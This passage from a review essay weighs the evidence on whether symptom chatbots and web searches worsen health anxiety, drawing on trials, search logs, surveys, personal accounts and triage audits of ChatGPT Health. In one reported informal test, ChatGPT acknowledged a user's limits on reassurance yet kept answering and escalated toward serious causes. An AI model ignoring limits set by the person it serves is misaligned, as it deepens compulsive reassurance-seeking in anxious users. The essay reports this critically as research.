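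There is good evidence that a chatbot can do the first of these. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment through the Fitbit app in which 13,917 people described real symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information, either by asking set questions from medical training or by choosing their own, and were on average 27.6% more accurate than the version led by the user. Accuracy was 77.5% with the set questions and 72.1% when the chatbot chose its own, a gap that could be due to chance.

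In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared an ordinary chatbot with one that asked for missing context before it answered. They preferred the one that asked and rated it as more efficient, so users don't seem to mind the delay caused by the questions.

But the accuracy score in the Fitbit experiment counts an answer as correct if the right diagnosis is anywhere among the chatbot's five suggestions. It doesn't measure whether users can pick out the right one, the step where Bean and colleagues found the larger loss. A list of five possible causes also encourages base-rate neglect, so the woman with the headache might get a more accurate list from such a chatbot and be no less anxious.

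### Trials that came close to measuring worry

As of early December 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have measured people's worry about their health before and after they discussed their own symptoms with a general-purpose chatbot, whether or not they had high health anxiety.

Large trials of these tools do exist. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app, which compared three chatbots for people preparing to see a doctor. Participants reported how prepared, confident and satisfied they felt, but the main findings don't include worry. Syfrah (2025), a website that reproduces trial registrations, lists a study of 6,360 adults in China who used either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine. Its design is very similar to Levine and Mehrotra's, with 48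 vignettes and the same four levels of care, and it improves on theirs by assigning the tool at random. But its registered outcomes cover only diagnosis and triage, and leave out the earlier study's question about anxiety.

Most trials of chatbots and anxiety test chatbots that deliver therapy, and their results are mixed. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pooled eight studies with 1,161 participants and found practically no effect on anxiety. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled 18 studies of adolescents and young adults and found a modest reduction of 0.37 standard deviations, though results varied widely between studies.

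Neither result applies to chatbots that answer symptom questions. A therapy chatbot for health anxiety should help people stop asking for reassurance, while these chatbots provide it. One kind could work well and the other badly, even if both ran on the same model.

Other studies are more relevant to health worries but have weak designs. In Hong Kong, *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline* randomly assigned 124 people to a chatbot or a hotline. General anxiety in the chatbot group fell from 4.74 to 3.40 on a 21-point scale, but this group had little anxiety to begin with. A fair comparison is also difficult because 21 of the 62 people assigned to the hotline did not complete both questionnaires. *Evaluating the effectiveness of an artificial intelligence–based chatbot for reducing dental anxiety* found that patients were less afraid of dental procedures after talking to a chatbot,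 but it had no control group. Fear of a known procedure is also easier to relieve with facts than fear of an unknown disease.

People with panic attacks would be an especially informative group to study, because an attack can feel like a medical emergency. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) cites a small trial in which a scripted chatbot reduced the severity of panic over four weeks while a book did not. It also notes that it is unclear what people with panic do after they read ChatGPT's replies. Some health-anxious people interviewed for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* recalled AI calming them more than web searches did, and a trial could test whether it does.

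### The missing trial

A trial to fill this gap would recruit people with a new symptom they had not yet looked up, including many with high health anxiety. A nurse would first send anyone with signs of an emergency to hospital. *An Examination of the Effects of Health-related Internet Use* (2018), a trial registration, provides a partial model for the rest of the design. In that trial, people with pathological health anxiety recall an emotional memory to make them anxious, and the researchers then assign them to search online or to wait.

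The new trial would need at least three groups: one that uses a chatbot, one that uses a search engine and one that waits. The waiting group is needed to tell whether worry would have faded by itself, and the search group to tell whether chatbots differ from what people used before. A fourth group that talked to a nurse would test the prediction by Zaboski and colleagues that the urge to ask again returns sooner after a chatbot's answer than after a person's.

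The most important design choice is when to measure worry. In an invented example, people start with a worry of 7 out of 10. The chatbot group drops to 4 straight after the conversation but is back at 7 the next morning, while the waiting group drops to 6 and then, by morning, to 3. Researchers who stopped measuring after the conversation would conclude that chatbots relieve worry, and those who continued overnight would conclude the opposite. They would therefore have to ask again after a few hours, a day and a week, and count how often people returned to the same question.

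They would also have to record appointments, tests and purchases over the following weeks. Doctors who did not know which group a person was in could then judge which of these the person had needed. Missed illness would be much harder to study. If one participant in 500 had a serious condition, a trial of 3,000 people would include about six such participants, far too few to compare the groups. The trial could therefore show whether chatbots lead to unneeded care, but not whether they also reduce the number of missed diseases.

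The trial would be large but feasible. It would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in worry of a fifth of a standard deviation. Detecting a difference of the same size between chatbots' effects on people with high and low health anxiety would take about 1,570 people per group, or roughly 6,300 for four groups, if each group had equal numbers of both. Breda and colleagues enrolled more than twice that number, all with real symptoms. Asking participants one question about worry before the conversation and one after it would have provided the short-term part of the answer.

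The waiting group would be the hardest to manage because its members could search on their phones. Martin and colleagues could not tell whether their patients searched on their own devices, and people with high health anxiety would be the most tempted to. If many in the waiting group did, the difference between the groups would shrink, and the trial would underestimate any effect of chatbots on worry.

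## Search logs, surveys and personal accounts

No one has run such a trial yet, so most of the evidence comes from people who chose whether to look something up. Search logs, surveys and personal accounts cover far more people or far longer periods than the experiments do, but they rarely show whether the searching caused the worry.

### Escalation in web searches

The best-known log study is *Cyberchondria*, by Ryen White and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who released it as a report in 2008 and published it as a paper in 2009. It used 11 months of browsing records from people who had installed a Microsoft toolbar and agreed to share their activity. White and Horvitz focused on 8,732 people who had searched for at least one of 12 common symptoms, such as headache, chest pain, fatigue or muscle twitching.

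The researchers counted an escalation when someone searched for a common symptom and then, in the same session, searched for a serious illness linked to it or added an alarming word such as "fatal". A session ended after 30 minutes without activity. Going from "headache" to "brain tumor treatment" counted as an escalation, but going from "headache" to "caffeine withdrawal symptoms" did not.

Of the 11,158 sessions that included a symptom, White and Horvitz's software classed 5.3% as escalations, 7.4% as moves to a common explanation, and the rest as neither. The researchers then checked 250 of the remaining sessions by hand, found many escalations that the software had missed, and raised their estimate of escalations to 32.7%.

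Part of that sixfold increase comes from a looser definition. The hand count includes sessions in which the person typed the serious illness before the symptom, or typed both in one query. A search for "headache" can't have led someone to "brain tumour" if they typed "brain tumour" first. Without those sessions the estimate falls to about 20%.

Even a true escalation may not be a needless alarm. The list of serious illnesses includes fairly common conditions such as anaemia, arthritis and irritable bowel syndrome, and angina is listed as both a serious illness and a common explanation. Someone who moves from "fatigue" to "anemia" may have found a likely cause. White and Horvitz also acknowledge that they can't tell from logs whether anyone became anxious, so they widened their definition of cyberchondria to include a heightened interest in serious illness, which means it covers people who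 are merely curious about tumours as well as those who are terrified.

Sessions with an escalation averaged 24.8 queries, compared with 16.6 in sessions that moved to a common explanation. The sessions with an escalation also had a higher proportion of medical pages from government, academic and non-profit sites, so unreliable websites are probably not the main cause of escalation. Reading more may make people fear worse diseases, but frightened people may also read more, and a long session gives anyone more chances to type the name of a disease.

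White and Horvitz's follow-up, *Studies of the Onset & Persistence of Medical Concerns in Search Logs*, followed about 170,000 people through early 2011 and looked at what each had searched for before naming a particular condition. People who named a benign condition had first made an average of 7.7 medical searches, compared with 5.3 for people who named a serious one. White and Horvitz suggest that the extra searching may have left the first group better informed, though they say they can't be sure.

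The follow-up also found that 60% of medical sessions began with the name of a condition rather than a symptom. Nearly all of those people had made a medical search in an earlier session, but some may have just seen a doctor or heard of a friend's diagnosis. A study of single sessions will miss where such a worry began.

### Serious causes on the results page

White and Horvitz also measured whether search results gave serious illnesses too much prominence. For each of three symptoms they picked two benign causes and one serious one, and counted how often web pages mentioned each cause together with the symptom. They compared a random sample of 40 million pages with the top ten results from Microsoft's general search engine and from its specialist health site. The serious cause received these shares of the mentions:

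| Symptom and serious cause | Random web pages | General search | Health site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache: brain tumour | 3% | 26% | 0% |
| Muscle twitches: ALS, a fatal nerve disease | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Chest pain: heart attack | 15% | 37% | 10% |

About one American in 10,000 develops a brain tumour each year, so a reader who took 26% as her own risk would be wrong by a factor of more than 2,000. The comparison is rough, but its flaws could not account for an error that large. Each percentage is a share among only three causes and would shrink if the list included migraine or dehydration, and the one in 10,000 figure applies to everyone, not just to people with headaches.

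The chest pain result is harder to criticise. Chest pain is far more likely to be caused by a heart attack than a headache is by a tumour, and quick treatment can save a life. A results page that mentions heart attacks prominently will frighten many people with heartburn, but it may also prompt someone who is having a heart attack to get to hospital in time.

White and Horvitz suggest that clicks help push alarming pages up the rankings, because search engines treat a click as a sign that a page is useful. If worried people click on the tumour page more than on the caffeine page, the tumour page rises and the next person is more likely to see it. They did not test this, and chatbots don't rank pages in this way, so the 2008 percentages are weak evidence about chatbot answers today. Researchers could, however, run the same count on those answers.

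### What Microsoft employees said

Because the logs couldn't show how anyone felt, White and Horvitz also sent a survey to 5,000 randomly chosen Microsoft employees. Of the 515 who completed it, 38% said that searching for health information had at some point made them more anxious. Only 3.5% considered themselves hypochondriacs, which suggests that people without severe health anxiety can also find searching upsetting.

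Nearly two-thirds of the respondents who had become more anxious blamed pages that mentioned serious causes, and only 11% blamed the order of the results. Yet 78% of all respondents had at least once read that order as a ranking of how likely each illness was. People may make this mistake without noticing that it worries them.

Almost a quarter of the respondents, 122 people, said that something they read online had led them to make a medical appointment they would not otherwise have made. Of these, 73% said the appointment reassured them that their worries weren't justified. White and Horvitz take this to mean that the other 27% had a condition that needed attention, but some of them could have been healthy and left unconvinced. If all 33 were ill, the searches brought in one ill person for nearly every three healthy ones, which would be an excellent ratio for a dangerous illness.

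The survey's response rate was 10%, and people with memorable experiences of health searches may have been more likely to answer. Two-thirds of the respondents were men, and their average age was 36. They worked for a software company, so they probably understood search engines better than most people did in 2008.

### Half a million Copilot conversations

The closest equivalent for chatbots, also from Microsoft, is *How people use Copilot for Health*. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 500,000 health conversations that people around the world had with Copilot in January 2026. To protect privacy, software removed personal details and a language model briefly summarized each conversation. The analysis used only these summaries.

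General health information made up 41% of the conversations. Another 10.9% were about symptoms, test results and similar concerns, and 8.0% were about managing a condition. A third of the symptom conversations concerned something new or unexpected. Costa-Gomes and colleagues regard the combined 19% for symptoms and condition management as a minimum, because people often ask about themselves in general terms. If the woman with the headache types "what causes headaches at night", her question counts as general information.

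Symptom questions make up a larger share of health conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (2026) puts the share at 15% to 18% among ChatGPT users. In Brazil the share is 14.9% among users aged 18 to 25 and 21.6% among those aged 36 and over. Older people have more symptoms to ask about, so this difference needn't mean that they worry more.

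Copilot users ask more personal questions later in the day. In a shorter account of the research, Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah report in *Health Check* that emotional wellbeing accounts for 3.4% of health conversations in the morning and daytime, 4.3% in the evening and 5.2% at night. Questions about symptoms also make up a larger share at night. Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out that doctors are hardest to reach at night and that people's mood tends to worsen during the day.

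These figures are shares, however, and work-related conversations become less common at night. Medical paperwork and academic research together make up 21.4% of all health conversations. If both disappeared after dark, the share for emotional wellbeing would rise from 3.4% to about 4.3% without any more conversations about it. That could explain the evening figure but not the night-time one, so some of the change is probably real.

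The night-time pattern could arise because anxious people can consult an assistant at any hour instead of having to wait. It could equally well come from parents whose children wake up with a fever, and about one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone other than the user. Using an assistant at night may keep a frightened person awake, but it may also alert a parent that a baby's breathing needs urgent attention.

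Costa-Gomes and colleagues did not count escalations or repeated questions, and they had no data on what people did after the conversation. Chat logs could be much better than search logs for studying escalation because they contain both sides of the exchange. Researchers could see, for example, whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned a brain tumour, and whether the user came back an hour later to ask again.

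Researchers could also combine the logs with questionnaires. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) did this for depression. People who scored above a common threshold for depressive symptoms devoted an average of 5.7% of their ChatGPT use to mental health, compared with 3.1% for others. The same method with a health anxiety questionnaire could show whether anxious people ask the same question more often.

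### Surveys of people who use AI and symptom checkers

The largest survey to examine both anxiety and the use of AI for health questions covered nearly 100,000 young adults in the United States. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) reports that those who asked generative AI about their health had 52% greater odds of screening positive for clinically significant anxiety and 46% greater odds of screening positive for depression.

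About 52% of those who asked AI about their health screened positive for anxiety, compared with about 43% of those who didn't. The AI users were therefore about 1.2 times as likely to screen positive, a gap of nine percentage points. "52% greater odds" makes the difference sound larger because odds compare the people who have something with the people who don't. For a common condition, this makes an odds ratio look much bigger than the ratio of the two percentages. The odds figure is also adjusted for differences in age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic status.

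The survey also screened for anxiety in general, which includes worry about money or exams, rather than health anxiety specifically. Its data date from 2023 and 2024, when far fewer people used chatbots and the early users may have been unusual.

Symptom checkers also seem to attract anxious people. *Only the anxious ones* (Wetzel, Klemmt and colleagues, 2024) found that health anxiety predicted who used symptom checker apps. More than half the users scored above the clinical cut-off on the Whiteley Index, a health anxiety questionnaire, according to a summary in *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025).

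That proportion is far above any estimate for the general population, but it depends heavily on the questionnaire and on where researchers recruit participants. *Use of Web-Based Health Services in Individuals With and Without Symptoms of Hypochondria* found symptoms of hypochondria in 25.5% of German users of online health services, compared with an estimated 6.7% of the population. Its participants were recruited mainly through advertisements on health websites, which anxious people visit more often.

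Anxious people may use these tools because they find them comforting. In a British survey, *Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom*, ease of use was the strongest predictor of using a symptom checker, followed by feeling reassured by it. Either lasting relief or short-lived relief that brings people back to the tool would produce this result.

How people feel after checking symptoms online seems to depend on how anxious they already are about their health. In a 2016 survey by Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues, people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking, while people with low health anxiety felt more relieved. People who spent longer checking reported more anxiety during and afterwards.

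Surveys rely on people remembering how they felt, and someone with high health anxiety may best remember the searches that frightened her. Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues did their study before ChatGPT existed, so their results concern web pages rather than one reply tailored to the user.

### Does worry come before the search?

The Florida survey would look the same whether asking AI about their health made young adults anxious or anxiety led them to ask (reverse causation). Yusen Zhai, who led the research, says the direction of causation is unknown. He describes how a cycle of questions and answers might increase distress, but also says AI could be a way for students to seek help.

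A small difference in how willing anxious people and others are to ask AI about their health would be enough to produce the survey's result, even if AI made no one more anxious. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 out of every 1,000 young adults asked AI about their health. By the survey's percentages, 104 of those 200 would be anxious, as would 344 of the other 800. This means that 23% of the anxious people would have asked AI, compared with 17% of the rest.

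A third factor could also cause both, and physical illness seems the most obvious candidate. A student newly diagnosed with a bowel disease, for example, has more questions to ask and more reason to be anxious. The university's list of factors the researchers accounted for doesn't include physical illness.

Following the same people over time helps identify causes, because a cause has to come before its effect, but the evidence even from such studies is mixed. Schuster, Ghaiumy Anaraky and Cotten (2023), in *Online health information seeking and the association with anxiety among older adults*, note that some studies found more health searching among anxious people, while others found less searching or no difference.

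TePoel and colleagues' survey, repeated every two months, gives the most informative results. Searching predicted a later rise in health anxiety only among people who had little of it. This seems to contradict Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues, who found that the highly anxious were the ones who felt worse. Both could be right if they describe different timescales. A highly anxious person may feel terrible for an evening but be back at her usual level two months later, while a calmer person may feel relieved each time but slowly get into the habit of checking. TePoel and colleagues were also less likely to detect a small effect in the highly anxious group, which was only a sixth as large as the other.

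Repeated surveys can still mislead if they mix comparisons between people with comparisons of the same person over time. People who search a lot may be consistently more anxious than people who search little, even if no one becomes more anxious after searching more than usual. Only a rise in a person's own anxiety after she searches more than usual would suggest that cutting down would help her. Svestkova, Smahel and Dedkova (2025), in *Relationship Between Adolescent Health Anxiety and Health-Related Internet Use*, point out that studies of health anxiety have lacked evidence about changes within the same person.

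Daily diaries could provide that evidence for chatbots. *More than Decision Support* (2026) had patients who used language models record in a daily diary how the model had influenced their emotional state. Patients have less time to forget when they write daily, but this question requires them to judge what caused their feelings. It would be better to ask them at fixed times how worried they were, including on days when they didn't use a chatbot, so that researchers could compare days with and without chatbot use.

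### Two people and ChatGPT

George Mallon, a 46-year-old from Liverpool, had a routine blood test whose preliminary results suggested that he might have blood cancer. He told The Atlantic for *The ChatGPT Symptom Spiral* (2026) that he estimated he had spent more than 100 hours in ten days talking to ChatGPT while he waited for further tests.

The tests showed he didn't have cancer, but for months he kept asking ChatGPT about every sensation. He became convinced he had another cancer, multiple sclerosis or ALS. Because of these conversations, he saw several specialists and had MRI scans of his head, neck and spine. He eventually stopped with the help of a mental health coach and anxiety medication, but later relapsed briefly.

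Mallon's case covers every step from question to worry to medical care, which few studies do, but it can't show what would have happened without ChatGPT. His fear began with a real test result, and many people in his position would have spent those days searching Google. Mallon blames the cancer scare and ChatGPT together for his health anxiety, and says the chatbot kept it going after the tests came back clear.

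*Can I Trust My Body?*, an autoethnography (a researcher's study of his own life), describes a happier experience. Dongyijie Primo Pan, a researcher in his twenties who has panic disorder, examined 87 conversations with ChatGPT and 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms over three years. He used ChatGPT in 31 of the episodes.

Pan once consulted ChatGPT when his hands and feet had gone numb and he feared a stroke. ChatGPT explained that rapid breathing can cause numbness on both sides of the body. He later found the same sensation much less frightening and does not recall being troubled by it after autumn 2025. Another time, he kept reporting his blood pressure, and ChatGPT told him to stop measuring it. He then admitted that he had taken more than 30 readings in half an hour. He felt less trapped in cycles of searching than he had with search engines, and he phoned friends and family much less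 often during attacks.

ChatGPT also gave him new things to fear. After he took a prescribed sedative during an attack, it listed the drug's serious reactions, and he began checking himself for them. In a calmer period, it told him he could stop monitoring his blood pressure if the readings stayed normal for two or three days. He immediately asked whether his blood pressure was stable, and ChatGPT said it was and gave him another set of criteria. Some of the advice was unsafe, including a mention of breathing into a paper bag.

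ChatGPT influenced what he did as well as how he felt. At its suggestion, he wore a continuous glucose monitor for several weeks after a hospital visit. The readings reassured him because he no longer had to guess whether low blood sugar was making him feel unwell. That reassurance doesn't show that he medically needed the device, and a tool that calms someone can also lead him to rely on measurements.

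Pan's full panic attacks became much less frequent over the three years, but not all of the improvement can be attributed to ChatGPT, because he also saw a counsellor every month and took maintenance medication for much of that time. Comparing the 31 episodes in which he used ChatGPT with the 12 in which he didn't would not show how much it helped, because he may have used it when an attack was worse or when he was alone. He also did all the coding himself, so nobody else checked his interpretation of the conversations.

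The most important difference between the two men may be that Pan already had a diagnosis. He knew that panic could cause a racing heart and numb hands, and ChatGPT could remind him of an explanation that was usually correct. He also had a treatment plan and people to call. Mallon had an unexplained test result and then a series of sensations with no diagnosis, so each answer that reassured him about one disease still left others possible.

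Pan's record supports this explanation. In June 2025 he woke up dizzy with low blood pressure, the opposite of what he expected in a panic attack. Friends and family did not manage to reassure him, and he called emergency services. Unfamiliar symptoms could still set off his old fear, even though familiar ones had become easier to bear. His psychiatrist warned that this kind of support could be riskier for older people and those with heart disease, who might accept a familiar explanation for a dangerous symptom.

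Other people credit a chatbot with saving their lives. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026) reports that such stories are increasingly common online, and gives the example of Bethany Crystal, who woke from a nap with red spots all over her legs. Journalists and social media users have good reason to share both kinds of story, but hardly anyone makes a video about asking ChatGPT about an ordinary headache.

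### What therapists see

A journalist at The Atlantic who has had health anxiety spoke to four therapists who treat it. All four had clients who used chatbots for reassurance, and all were concerned about this. Lisa Levine, a psychologist who specialises in anxiety and OCD, said that chatbots' immediate, personal answers reinforce the habit of seeking reassurance more strongly than Google does. For some of her clients, talking to a chatbot has become a compulsion of its own.

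Therapists disagree about what to do. Elliot Kaminetzky, an expert on OCD, suggested that people tell the chatbot about their health anxiety and instruct it to let them ask about each concern only once. Others objected that asking even once is still reassurance seeking. When the journalist tried to set limits of this kind, ChatGPT acknowledged them but kept answering. When asked about an invented pain in the right side, it suggested increasingly serious causes and ended every reply with an invitation to continue. This was an informal test by one person, who kept asking worried questions, but it suggests that users can't rely on such an instruction.

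Pan's counsellor agreed with Pan that ChatGPT could serve as a medically knowledgeable friend, but he worried that it might agree too readily and that Pan might withdraw from other people.

Therapists can describe in detail how a harmful pattern develops, and their reports are good evidence that it exists. But the reports don't reliably show how common it is, because people see a therapist for health anxiety only when their worry has become hard to live with. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a symptom. The answer settles the matter for 950 of them, and the other 50 start asking again and again. If ten of those 50 go to a therapist, she will meet ten people whose worry the chatbot made worse and none of the 950 it helped, so she can't tell from her caseload whether it helped anyone.

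The therapists' theory also affects how they interpret what clients tell them. In online groups for health anxiety, some people say AI makes them spiral and others say it calms them. According to The Atlantic, psychologists worry most about the people it calms, because they expect the relief to maintain the condition. They may be right, but this interpretation means that neither kind of report can count against the theory.

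People whom a chatbot wrongly reassured are missing from therapists' caseloads too, because they have no reason to see an anxiety specialist. If one of them turns out to be seriously ill, the first clinician to hear about the conversation may be an emergency doctor, and only if someone asks about it.

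## Audits of triage advice

Surveys and therapists reach people only after a conversation with an assistant has affected them. An audit tests the advice directly. Researchers put the same patient cases to one or more tools and compare the advice with what doctors would recommend. This shows how often a tool recommends care that a patient doesn't need, and how often it fails to recommend care that they do. No ill or worried person receives the advice, so an audit can't show whether it frightens people or sends them to hospital.

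### How a vignette audit works

Most audits follow a procedure that dates from 2015. Researchers collect vignettes, often from medical textbooks, and doctors agree on the right level of care for each one. The usual levels are emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care (treating the problem at home or waiting for it to pass). Somebody then types each case into the tool. The researchers sort the tool's advice into the same three levels and calculate how often it matches the doctors' answer.

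This count weights all errors equally. When the doctors' answer is self-care, a tool that advises an appointment this week scores the same as one that advises going to hospital at once.

*How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) explains that every step of an audit can distort the result. Textbook cases are tidier than real complaints, and the clinicians who write them often already know the diagnosis. Symptom checkers ask about details that the written case leaves out, so the tester has to guess. Some audits rely on a single doctor for the right answers. Audits may also differ on whether advice to visit an urgent care clinic counts as emergency care.

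Kopka and Feufel recommend that an audit use at least 45 vignettes based on real patients, two panels of doctors to set the answers, and at least two people to type in the cases. They chose 45 because it is manageable, and acknowledge that nobody knows the best number. An audit that met these standards would still measure only what they call technical accuracy. People may ignore or misunderstand good advice, as many participants did when Bean and colleagues asked them to use chatbots on vignettes.

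### Symptom checkers before chatbots

Semigran, Linder, Gidengil and colleagues (2015) tested 23 free symptom checkers on 45 vignettes, 15 each for emergencies, non-emergency cases and self-care cases. The checkers gave the right advice in 80% of emergencies, 55% of non-emergency cases and 33% of self-care cases. Overall, the best checker was right 78% of the time and the worst 33%. Semigran and colleagues concluded that the advice was generally risk averse and encouraged people to seek care when they could have looked after themselves.

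The poor result on self-care came partly from checkers that never recommended it, including iTriage, which always recommended emergency care. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the 11 checkers that could give all three kinds of advice. In the self-care cases, these correctly recommended self-care 46% of the time, a doctor 36% of the time and emergency care 18% of the time.

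At those percentages, a far larger share of the checkers' alarms would be false among real users than in the audit, where a third of the cases were emergencies. When the 11 checkers recommended emergency care in the audit, they were right 62% of the time. If 1,000 people used them, of whom 20 had an emergency, 380 needed an ordinary appointment and 600 needed no care, the checkers would send about 246 people to emergency care at the same error rates, and only 16 of those would need it. This mix of users is invented, but any realistic mix has few emergencies, so an audit with equal thirds makes an alarm look much more reliable than it would be in use.

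Schmieding and colleagues tested 22 checkers on the same 45 vignettes in 2020. Median accuracy was 56%, compared with 59% five years earlier, but the balance of errors had changed. Among checkers that could advise self-care, over-triage was 2.8 times as common as under-triage in 2015, but the two were almost equally common in 2020. The share of emergencies these checkers missed rose from 21% to more than 40%. Only eight checkers appeared in both audits, so some of the change may reflect which products were on the market. Still, the typical checker in 2020 raised fewer false alarms and missed more emergencies, and was no better at distinguishing emergencies from less urgent cases.

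*The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) covers ten studies, six of which had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. Average triage accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. The advice was often cautious, but not always. In a study of eye conditions, for example, the symptom checker gave the right advice in 39% of emergencies and 88% of less urgent cases.

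A good symptom checker can catch most emergencies without sending many other patients to emergency care. *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* (2025) tested four checkers available in the UK on 51 vignettes chosen to resemble a GP's day on call. The best known, Ada, recognised 13 of the 14 emergencies and correctly kept about 90% of the other 37 cases out of emergency care. However, nine in ten of the vignettes came from earlier published audits, so developers could have seen them.

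### ChatGPT Health in January 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. Ramaswamy, Tyagi, Hugo and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

One audit tested ChatGPT Health on 30 clinical scenarios, each written in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests, blood pressure and examination findings. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether something such as a lack of insurance made care hard to get, and whether friends or family had played the symptoms down. In each of the 960 answers, ChatGPT Health had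 to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department at once.

Three physicians on the research team set the right answers from clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely. For half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The headline results come from the other half, which had a single right answer:

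| Right level of care | Vignettes (scenarios) | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 (4) | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 8 (4) | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 (5) | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 4 (2) | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health did well on cases in the middle of the scale, but it over-triaged most of the mildest cases and under-triaged about half of the most serious ones. A single tendency to recommend seeing a doctor fairly soon would explain both errors.

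The small number of non-urgent scenarios is a serious weakness. The audit's 60 vignettes are well above Kopka and Feufel's minimum, but its result for non-urgent cases rests on only four scenarios: a sore throat with a mild fever, harmless palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise, and bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult. Results varied widely among these four. According to the breakdown by specialty in Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement, ChatGPT Health over-triaged the rectal bleeding in 31 of 32 answers, the palpitations in 20, the blood in the urine in 19 and the sore throat in 13.

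The audit counted any advice beyond monitoring at home as over-triage, including a routine appointment several weeks away. Many people who saw blood in their urine would want a doctor's opinion, and another case of blood in the urine in the same audit does need one, because it may be cancer. Some of the 64.8% is therefore mild caution about symptoms that can have a serious cause. The figure is not the share of healthy people whom ChatGPT Health sends to hospital.

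ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 34.4% of its answers to non-urgent vignettes that included measurements such as examination findings or blood results, and in 95.3% of its answers to those that gave only symptoms and history. The higher figure is closer to the situation of someone at home, who rarely has recent results like these to report. But the physicians' answer was the same for both versions, even though a normal test result is evidence that nothing is wrong. Without that result, advice to see a doctor may be reasonable, because the patient would need the visit to get the test.

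### Four emergency vignettes

There is even less evidence for the 51.6% figure, which represents 33 errors in 64 answers to four vignettes. The vignettes are two versions each of an asthma attack and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the errors. The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, blood gas results suggest that the patient's breathing is starting to fail. ChatGPT Health often noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

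After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four more: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Adding these to the original 64 answers lowers the under-triage rate from one in two to about one in six. Neither rate is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. The contrast suggests that it recognises textbook emergencies but has more trouble with conditions that are still getting worse.

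The 16 variants add less evidence than the total of 960 answers suggests. Another reviewer comment noted that the changes in wording mostly didn't change the advice, so many of the answers are near-repeats. They show that ChatGPT Health's advice on a given asthma case is fairly stable, but not how it would handle other asthma cases.

One of the changes did affect the advice on borderline cases. When friends or family had played the symptoms down, the advice differed from ChatGPT Health's original answer 13.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% without such a remark. Of the 40 altered answers across both conditions, 21 recommended less urgent care. Reassurance from friends or family therefore seems to have made the advice less consistent without making it much less urgent. This gives little support to the idea that a chatbot simply adopts the level of concern in the user's message.

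ChatGPT Health also had to give a confidence percentage with each answer, which averaged 79% when the answer was right and 76% when it was wrong. When Ramaswamy and colleagues compared answers to the same vignette, confidence did not predict accuracy, so the percentage would give users almost no help in deciding whether to worry.

More worryingly, in a separate test of suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line's number appeared for only four of 14 vignettes. It never appeared in the 160 answers to the other ten. This finding covers more scenarios (seven) than the emergency figure does, but it concerns a safety feature of the product, not the urgency of the chatbot's written advice.

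Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care, but did not mention how few such cases there were. OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model.

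### How the answer format changes the result

OpenAI's objection about typical use is partly testable. The audit's prompt forbade ChatGPT Health to use outside information or ask questions, and required it to pick one letter. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much these rules affected the result. ChatGPT Health was not available to the researchers in Australia, so they tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

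An early version of the paper reported that the models were 6.4 percentage points more accurate when messages sounded like a patient's and the answers were unrestricted. It tested this on 17 scenarios of its own and concluded that natural interaction "rescues" triage. The current version withdraws this as a general claim because the result reversed on the 60 original vignettes.

For this larger test they had each vignette rewritten in a patient's words, without adding or removing facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites. Six models then answered in four formats:

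| Wording | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

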